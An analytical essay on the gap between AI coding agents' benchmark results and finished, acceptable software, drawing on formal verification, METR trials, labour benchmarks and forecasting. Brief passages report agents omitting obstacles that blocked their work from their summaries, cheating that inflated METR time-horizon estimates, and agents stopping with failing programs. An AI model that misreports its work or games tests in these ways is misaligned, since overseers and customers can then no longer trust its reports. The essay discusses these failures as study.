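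This is strong evidence against the broadest version of the capability claim, that models can't deal with rare faults. Cherny gave a smaller example involving race conditions, which Osmani lists among the hard problems. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 describe one of Anthropic's own code libraries in a formal language. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs and race conditions.

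### What the proofs leave out

The 239 proofs don't establish whether a library gives the right answer. They would hold for a decompression library that returned an empty file every time, for the archive program that overwrites login settings, and for Django's password check even with the timing leak. The proofs mostly concern memory safety, where the agents in Wu and colleagues' benchmark already did best, and don't cover the privacy rules that those agents almost always missed.

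They also apply only to the code that the test programs reach, and only when it runs one task at a time. Most servers and personal computers don't use RISC-V chips, and a library compiled for another processor is different machine code that needs its own proof. A week later, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) announced what he believes is the first published proof to cover a complete Linux program on x86, the most common type of server processor.

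The real machine may also differ from the model. Coopersmith (2026), in *Re*, notes that formal proofs gave no protection against Spectre and Meltdown, two security flaws in processors, because the chips did things the models left out. The software underneath a verified program can be faulty too. kirancodes, in *Who watches the watchers*, had Claude run more than 105 million fuzzing trials on a formally verified compression library. The trials found one memory vulnerability, in the software that runs programs written in the proof language, and four inputs that caused crashes.

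Anthropic compares its project with seL4, a small operating system kernel that people verified by hand. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), a summary of Kleppmann's post, says the verification took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. Claude's proofs are about 900 times as long in total, but they establish much less about each program. The seL4 proofs show that the kernel does exactly what its specification describes, and that one application can't read or change another's data without permission. The comparison shows that proofs now take much less work to produce, but it doesn't show that Claude has repeated the seL4 verification 123 times.

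AI has also begun to prove stronger properties. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows its published standard. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved central security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, including the specification. If those lines describe the wrong property, the proof can be valid and the app still insecure. The seL4 project gives the same warning about its own proofs, which establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

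There were published descriptions of zlib and Signal to start from, but most programs people request from an agent have none. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, think writing the specification is now the bottleneck. Models can still search for faults without a specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using models to find violations of a program's unwritten rules, and the simplest methods worked best.

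Writing down even one such rule often helps. For the archive program, the rule could be that no archive may make it write outside the folder the user chose. An agent can then try to break the rule with hostile archives, or try to prove that no archive can break it.

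## Counting the human time needed to finish

Somebody has to write that rule, read the agent's code, test it and fix what is wrong. So an agent can get a program "80% done" and still save very little time.

### From a share of the work to a speedup

Suppose a job takes a programmer 10 hours by hand. An agent does a share s of that effort for free, and the rest takes as long as it would have anyway. The speedup is the old time divided by the new time:

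speedup = 1 / (1 − s)

If s is 0.8, the programmer has 2 hours of work left and finishes 5 times as fast. But "80% done" usually describes features or tests, not effort. If 80% of the features would have taken only 20% of the effort, s is 0.2, 8 hours of work remain, and the speedup is 1.25. If a working program takes a ninth of the effort needed for the final product, as Brooks's rule of thumb suggests, getting that program with no work makes the whole project only 1.125 times as fast.

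These are upper limits, because the programmer also has to review and repair the agent's work. If that takes a share r of the original effort, the formula becomes

speedup = 1 / (1 − s + r)

The agent saves time only if r is smaller than s. For the 10-hour job:

| Hours of work the agent replaces | Hours of review and repair | Total human hours | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 5.00 |
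| 8 | 3 | 5 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 9 | 11 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 3 | 11 | 0.91 |

A programmer who spends three hours on review is still twice as fast if the agent replaced eight hours of work, but slower than working by hand if it replaced only two.

The remaining work may take longer for a programmer who didn't write the first part, as Osmani's trouble explaining a merged feature suggests, but the agent may also help with it. METR estimated that each of four passing pull requests still needed 26 minutes of work. That would mean a threefold speedup if reading the agent's code took no time.

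The formula should include only human hours. The agent that rebuilt gotree ran for 14 hours, but a person could have left it unattended for most of that time.

### A trial in which AI tools slowed developers down

It is hard to measure s and r separately, but a trial can measure the total. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran one for METR (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The 16 developers worked on large open-source projects where they had an average of five years' experience. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The recorded time included any changes that reviewers asked for afterwards.

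Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they still thought it had cut it by 20%. At the measured slowdown, a task that takes two hours by hand takes about 2 hours and 23 minutes with AI. A developer who spends that long and believes AI saved 20% must think the task would have taken about three hours without it. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were also wrong, predicting savings of 39% and 38%.

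Screen recordings show that the developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. If the recorded tasks were typical, a job that would take 100 minutes by hand took 119 with AI, including about 15 minutes of review, cleanup and waiting. The other 104 minutes, which include writing prompts, are still slightly more than 100, so the tools didn't save time overall even without counting that work and waiting. The developers also accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

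Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings. Someone who has worked on a project for five years knows the code and its unwritten rules, and the AI lacked that knowledge. They thought AI might well speed up work substantially on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The tools are also nearly two years old, so the 19% slowdown is out of date. The developers' mistaken impression is still relevant because many companies have only their programmers' impressions as evidence.

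### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. The plausible range runs from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so either group might have gained nothing.

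METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

Suppose AI saves 50% of the time on four tasks out of ten and 5% on the other six, and all ten take equally long by hand. The true saving is 23%. If a developer keeps the four tasks with the larger saving out of the trial, the trial measures 5%.

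METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the selection worse. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and then found it hard to say how long either task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned by coin flip to be done without AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalyzes these data and estimates speedups of 5% to 25%, depending on the context. One combined estimate is 20%, but it is based on values deliberately chosen to lean toward high speedups.

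### The newest estimates

One remedy METR proposed was to give everyone the same task, so that nobody could hold tasks back. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot of this design. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes (further trains) an AI model. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight, a 1.8x speedup.

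Counting only active human time avoids the problem of developers doing other work while an agent runs. But every participant had an AI model, so the pilot measures how much better the newer model is, not how much time it saves compared with working by hand. The gain may also be smaller on work that needs a lot of review, because a maintainer's approval is harder to check than running time.

Estimates that compare AI with no AI are slightly older and rest on weaker methods. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents thought AI had made them 3 times as fast, at the median, and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Looking back, they put the gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times, although METR's first trial, with different people, measured a slowdown at about that time. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they had the earlier trial in mind.

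Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied standard economic models to this figure and inferred that coding agents alone more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with this inference. It assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, which is a large assumption because the projects that adopted Cursor also produced several times as many lines at first, but lost the gain after a month or two.

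Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each merged change to OpenAI's Codex without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's changes amounted to more than 24 hours of such work. If the estimates are right and the contributor did all the work that day, they did more than an engineer without AI could have done in 24 hours without sleep. But an engineer without AI might have chosen to build less.

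AI tools probably save experienced developers time now, since even the second trial's biased estimates lean toward a saving. The size of the saving is much less certain, because all the estimates of a doubling or more depend on self-reports, line counts or the judgment of AI models.

### When an agent reports that it has finished

An agent usually ends its work with a summary of what it did. A customer who trusts the summary will skip the review, so r will look like zero until the faults appear. An agent's decision to stop is weak evidence that the program is finished, since nearly all the agents at ProgramBench's launch stopped before they had to, with programs that still failed some tests.

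Summaries can also leave out the most important fact. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. It makes sense to ask an agent what it could not find, what it replaced with a placeholder and what it did not test. The reviewer needs to check the answers too, but they provide a place to start.

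*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports how agents performed on a benchmark of 240 real freelance projects. It found that 35.7% of the agents' deliverables were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupt files or similar technical problems. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Anyone who opened the file would have noticed, and Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check their own work.

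Other failures take more effort to find. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. Someone who looked only at the picture would have missed the problems with the model.

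The Center for AI Safety now has a second agent criticize each deliverable until the critic approves it or the money runs out. This improves the work, but a customer may still reject what the critic approved. The center also built an AI judge and adjusted it until its acceptance rate on older models matched that of human evaluators. On GPT-5.5's deliverables, the judge accepted 17.9% and the humans accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge accepted everything the humans did, they rejected about two thirds of the work it approved. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing agents but not for deciding whether a particular job is finished.

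### When the customer decides what counts as finished

The projects in the Remote Labor Index include 3D models, architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. Professionals had completed each one, in a median of 11.5 hours and at a median price of $200. Three evaluators compare the agent's version with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

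The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, almost twice the 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives newer figures from comparisons Anthropic published in November: 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

Part of the increase came from the harness. At first each agent could spend up to $30 per project, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5. By then the agents also had the AI critic, up to 24 hours per project, and more than 30 professional applications. Some of the older models might have scored higher under these conditions.

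OpenAI's GDPval, another benchmark of professional work, produces much higher scores than the Remote Labor Index. In GDPval, experts compare a model's deliverable with a professional's without knowing which is which. Mazeika and colleagues described models as near human parity on GDPval when the best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index, their own benchmark, was 2.5%. GPT-5's work won or tied in about 39% of GDPval's comparisons, but its automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was 1.7%.

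The difference in success criteria probably explains only a small part of this gap. On both benchmarks, an agent succeeds if its work is at least as good as a professional's. The Remote Labor Index also requires that a client would accept the work, whereas a GDPval expert may prefer the better of two flawed documents. For this difference to explain the whole gap, clients would have to reject about 96% of the work that experts had judged equal or better.

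Grading the same work, the AI judge accepted 2.9 times as many of GPT-5.5's deliverables as the human evaluators did and 2.3 times as many of Opus 4.8's, which gives a rough idea of how much grading alone can matter. If a more lenient criterion in GDPval accounted for a factor of 3, the tasks themselves would still have to account for a factor of nearly 8. Having both kinds of grader assess the same deliverables would give a better estimate.

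GDPval and Remote Labor Index tasks probably differ mainly in the kind of work, not its length. GDPval has more writing, research and administration, while many Remote Labor Index projects require an agent to judge images, sound or motion. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects took people longer. Models failed at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some coding jobs that would take a person hours.

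The Remote Labor Index also leaves out back-end development, because evaluators could not easily judge it on a web page. Its 41.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a customer would accept a compiler or a command-line tool. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that the tasks on both benchmarks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole profession's work.

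The criterion's effect is easier to see when the tasks stay similar. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on Epoch AI's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the available points. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The 65% is partial credit, so it doesn't show how many hours a person would need to bring the work up to that standard.

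An acceptance rate can be turned into hours more directly. Suppose a customer lets an agent try first, spends c hours checking the result, and hires a professional for the full 11.5 hours if it is unacceptable. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the expected human time is

c + (1 − p) × 11.5

Mazeika and colleagues' evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average, or 0.19 hours, to check the work. With that checking time and a success rate of 41.3%, the expected time is 6.9 hours, a speedup of about 1.7. At the original 2.5%, it is 11.4 hours, which saves almost no time. However, the evaluators could compare the work with a professional's finished version, which a customer normally doesn't have. At 41.3%, trying the agent first still saves human time as long as the check takes less than about 4 hours and 45 minutes.

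An AI attempt can save time but still lose money. At Fable 5's success rate of 15.8%, an attempt that used the full $150 budget would have saved an average of about $32 in fees on a $200 project.

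## Turning a demonstration or a score into a forecast

A customer who loses money on an agent this year may still want to know whether next year's will be worth paying for. Employers, investors and governments ask similar questions about longer periods, often starting from an impressive program or a high score. They can expect finished products too soon if they overlook the untested tail of the work, or too late if they treat it as a permanent barrier.

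### From one program to an economic effect

Suppose someone looks at a compiler written by AI agents and predicts that software companies will need half as many engineers in 2029. They first infer a capability (agents can write compilers), then a trend (each new model writes larger programs), then a date (agents will be able to write almost anything by 2029), and finally the effect on jobs.

Whether the compiler demonstrates the capability depends on how closely anyone has examined it. Thorough documentation and a large test suite used to suggest a careful team, because they took so much work. In a passage that Willison quoted in November, Kyle Kingsbury, who tests databases, argues that language models have made such signs of maturity easier to fake.

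A trend may cover only the part of the work that improves fastest. During 2026, the best almost-resolved rate on ProgramBench rose about fivefold, while the best strict rate on SlopCodeBench hardly changed. Extending the ProgramBench trend to 2029 gives a very different forecast from extending the SlopCodeBench trend.

To get a date, the forecaster also has to decide what counts as finished. The same trend gives an earlier date for a program that passes 95% of its tests than for one that a bank could run unattended. The effect on jobs depends on factors that no coding benchmark measures, such as demand for software. If agents double each engineer's output and companies respond by ordering twice as much software, the number of engineers stays the same.

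Each step can also make the forecast too pessimistic. Someone who saw Claude's compiler fail on "hello world" might have concluded that agents couldn't write compilers. Faulty benchmark tasks can make scores level off while the models are still improving.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Many forecasts of coding ability use METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. The length is the time a skilled person needs, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for 16 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. METR then runs the agent six times on each task, fits an S-shaped curve that relates success to task length, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

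The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizon followed a similar trend but was about five times shorter. A curve with that ratio has roughly this formula:

odds of success = (H / t)^0.86

Here H is the 50% horizon, t is the length of the task, and the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For a task of length H, the odds are 1, which means a 50% chance of success. For a task one fifth as long, the odds are 5^0.86, or about 4, which means an 80% chance.

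A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, would therefore have an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours. If the same curve held all the way to 99%, the model's 99% horizon would be less than five minutes, about 207 times shorter than its 50% horizon.

The five-minute figure only illustrates how much the required reliability matters. METR doesn't publish time horizons at 99% success because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%.

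A customer can't tell from a 50% success rate whether to try again after a failure. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where repeated attempts would help.

METR's tasks also leave out much of the last twenty percent. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic grading, and the people who attempt them have no more background than a new hire. Someone who already knows a project would often finish sooner, so a two-hour horizon covers less than two hours of that person's normal work.

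### When the models outgrow the tasks

METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used until this autumn. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of those 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. When a model solves nearly all the tasks, METR has very few failures from which to work out its limit. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May and put it at 16 hours or more, with a plausible range of 8.5 to 55. Understanding AI noted that the range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours.

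How cheating is scored can affect the estimate even more. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three reliable. Choices in the analysis also affect the estimate. In March, METR (2026) described correcting a statistical mistake that had raised recent models' 50% horizons by up to a quarter.

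On November 20, METR released an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that uses much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to a secondhand account of the main results, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon is still a fifth of the 50% horizon, it is now about one working day.

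The rate of growth is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon doubles and the growth from one model to the next stays the same.

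Doublings can come at a steady pace without being equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend from the years when models passed through the 2 to 30 minute range is thus a poor guide to later years. This finding doesn't explain the recent growth, which took place well above 30 minutes.

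A forecast usually depends more on the doubling time than on the exact target. Going from 3 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 9.4 doublings. This would take a little over three years if each doubling takes four months, and five and a half years if each takes seven. Raising the target from one working year to three adds only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster rate.

### Adding time for what a benchmark leaves out

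The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes how AI might take over AI research within a few years. Its *Timelines Forecast* tries to estimate the tail. It predicts when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extends METR's trend. The other, called benchmarks and gaps, starts with a predicted date for AI reaching the top of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds time for each further ability that a superhuman coder needs, such as handling large codebases or working without outside feedback.

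Suppose AI reaches the top of the benchmark in January 2027. If it then takes 6 months to get AI to handle large codebases, 8 more to get it to work without feedback and 4 more to cut its cost, the superhuman coder arrives after 18 months, in July 2028. Forecasters who use this method have to say what they think is missing, so others can dispute each item.

The list is also the method's weakness, because it includes only the gaps that somebody thought of. People have often discovered new ones after AI closed the old ones, so the forecast may be too early. It can just as easily be too late. The 18-month figure depends on companies closing one gap after another, but a better model might improve on all of them at once. If the three gaps closed at the same time, the superhuman coder would arrive after 8 months, in September 2027.

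The forecasters have since moved their dates both later and earlier. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which a later note raised to about 75%. By then the forecasters had replaced the original method with a new model and were forecasting an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for it had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo now expected horizons to double every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He had also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

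That last change shows how much the forecast depended on judgment. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in August that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They came to prefer extrapolating how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. This partly avoids the problem of unseen faults, because time engineers spend repairing an agent's work reduces the measured speedup, provided the measurement is accurate.

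In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. At this more demanding milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at 50%.

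Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues attribute a factor of 1.7 to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had put the chance of a factor that high by November below 4%.

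Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But if the estimate is roughly right, it suggests that AI can have a large effect before it can finish programs alone. Anthropic's engineers can finish what an agent leaves undone, so they may benefit years before a customer who has no engineers.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

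The record of past forecasts is a reason to be wary of adding a large discount for the tail. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best record on world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, and only the leaders of AI companies tended to be slightly too optimistic.

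Most forecasters on one panel expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that length in April. Todd predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, by the end of 2026. This was well above the average forecast, but AI scored 53% a year before that date. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

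Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he guessed that its future pace would be halfway between the old and new rates. He also read scores as if every percentage point counted the same. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Similarly, near the top of a scale, going from 90% to 95% halves the failures, just as going from 80% to 90% does.

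Almost all of these underestimates concern benchmarks, mathematics or revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. That revenue is evidence that customers find unfinished or imperfect work worth buying. But most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI wouldn't yet have a large effect on GDP or employment. The record is therefore good evidence that scores won't stall, but weaker evidence that the economic effects will follow quickly.

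Willison's browser forecast shows how to revise a prediction after an impressive demonstration. On January 8, 2026, he predicted that by 2029 somebody would build a full web browser mostly with AI, and that nobody would find it surprising. He thought existing test suites for web standards would make the job much easier. Less than two weeks later, after trying FastRender, he wrote that he might have been off by three years.

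FastRender wasn't a full browser, though, so Willison's original prediction had not yet come true. On January 27, after seeing the smaller browser that one engineer and one agent had built in three days, he kept the 2029 date but raised the standard, and he now expects a small team with AI assistance to build a "production-grade" browser by then. The revision seems sensible, because the demonstrations had shown that the visible part of a browser was much easier to build than he had thought but had revealed little about the rest.

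Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, made a more cautious revision the year before in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025). Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, especially on easily verified programming tasks, which could have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached little more than two hours, and Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat faster than in earlier years but without any very large jump. Nine months later, METR published a figure of at least 16 hours. The fast growth on easily verified tasks did come, but later than those arguments had suggested.

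### Work that nobody can grade automatically

A compiler's output is easy to check, and a company can use such checks to train a model by rewarding correct answers millions of times. Doing this is much harder for the choice of a research question or the design of a program that has to last ten years. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. When they had agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

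METR found a similar difference in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of them useful. Yet the newest models were "borderline above the bar", while those from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". METR's bar was presumably lower than real usefulness. Models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

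AI can improve quickly at open-ended work even as the gap between open-ended and verifiable tasks widens. If horizons grow tenfold in a year on verifiable tasks and threefold on open-ended ones, the ratio between them more than triples.

A gap between two horizons can be turned into a delay. If both grow at the same rate, the delay is

delay = doubling time × log₂(gap)

In METR's study of maintainers, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when its work was judged by tests and about 8 minutes when it was judged by maintainers. The first horizon is 6.25 times the second, a difference of 2.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, maintainers would accept models' work on tasks of a given length about eleven months after that work passed the tests.

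*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a much larger gap for research work inside AI companies. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a delay of 20 months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. When growth rates differ like this, the delay gets longer every year.

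Four months is a short period. Employees also probably give agents harder and vaguer jobs as the models improve, which could hold down the internal figure even if the models were getting better at every kind of work. Repeating a fixed set of internal tasks with each new model would give a fairer comparison.

The last twenty percent of software work probably won't shrink at a single rate. Models are likely to improve quickly on crashes, memory errors and differences from a reference program, which are easy to check. Good design and unstated privacy rules depend more on judgment. A forecaster can sort a program's known faults into these two groups and predict that models will handle the second group later.

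### The long wait for driverless cars

Self-driving cars are the best-known case of early success followed by a long tail of remaining problems. In 1995, a car from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98% of a 2,800-mile trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while researchers worked the accelerator and brakes. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and within two years its cars had completed ten difficult 100-mile routes with a person ready to take over. The project, which became the company Waymo, spent much of the next decade on situations that rarely come up in a demonstration drive. It opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

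By November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. According to the company's own analyses, its cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That month, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. It had also recalled its software several times in 2024 and 2025, once after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck while it was being towed at an odd angle.

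The crash figures and the suspension are compatible, because a car can be much safer than a person on an average mile and still do something at a roadblock that almost no person would do. Although the crash figures come from Waymo itself, they cover many millions of miles of ordinary driving and show a large improvement in safety. The freeway incidents that led to the suspension involved situations that may come up once in many thousands of trips, so someone who looked only at the crash rate would have missed them.

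The history also shows that a capability can exist before it has an effect. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers, as an example of people defending existing arrangements at the expense of progress. Regulators can delay a product that works, but they can also catch faults that don't show up in the company's averages.

Most software should get through its last twenty percent faster than self-driving cars did. A mistake on the road can kill someone, so developers have to find most of the faults before they remove the driver. A faulty compiler usually does almost no harm when it fails on a test machine, and developers can test thousands of copies at once. Nobody needs a state's permission to release a command-line tool. An unfinished program can also be useful to someone who avoids its broken features, while a car that drives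 itself 98% of the way still needs a driver for the whole trip.

Some software is closer to the driving case, or harder. A program that controls medical equipment or moves money can do serious harm the first time it fails. Programs on the internet also face attackers who search for the rarest faults, which few people do to cars in traffic. Forecasts for a private photo organizer and a payment system should therefore use different delays, even if an agent scores equally well on both.

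### One score, many dates

Suppose agents passed 80% of the tests on some benchmark in December 2025, 90% in June 2026 and 95% in December 2026. A company wants to know when they will pass 99.9%, which it considers good enough to sell.

A straight line through the last two scores rises five points in six months and reaches 100% in June 2027. This treats every point as equally hard, the mistake that Todd described. It makes more sense to follow the failures, which fell from 20% to 10% and then to 5%, halving every six months. Six more halvings would bring them to 0.08%, just past the target. The date depends on how long each one takes:

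| Time for each further halving of the failures | Date of the 99.9% score |
| --- | --- |
| 20% less than the one before | May 2028 |
| Always six months | December 2029 |
| 25% more than the one before | December 2033 |
| 50% more than the one before | July 2042 |
| Twice as much as the one before | December 2089 |

If each halving keeps taking six months, the company waits three years for six more halvings. If each takes 25% longer than the last, the next six take 7.5, 9.4, 11.7, 14.6, 18.3 and 22.9 months, and the company waits seven years. It is hard to tell these two cases apart from the past scores. If each halving had already been taking 25% longer than the last, the second would have taken seven and a half months instead of six, and a difference of six weeks could easily come from the timing of a model's release.

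Under Bishop and Bloomfield's formula, halving the worst-case failure rate requires doubling the total testing time. If developers do the same amount of testing every month, each halving takes twice as long as the one before, as in the last row. If the amount of testing doubles every six months, each halving takes six months. Anyone who assumes a constant lag is therefore assuming that developers will keep increasing testing and repair exponentially. This is more plausible with agents than it was with human testers, but only for faults that a machine can recognize.

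The company can start to distinguish the cases within a year. The constant lag implies a score of 98.75% in December 2027, while the lag that grows by 25% implies about 98.2%. The company should record both numbers now so that it can't reinterpret the result later to suit its plans.

A forecaster should check the tests before attributing a slowdown to the agents. If 0.5% of the tests are impossible to pass, the score will never reach 99.9%. Each halving of the measured failures will also take longer than the one before, even if the agents halve their real mistakes every six months.
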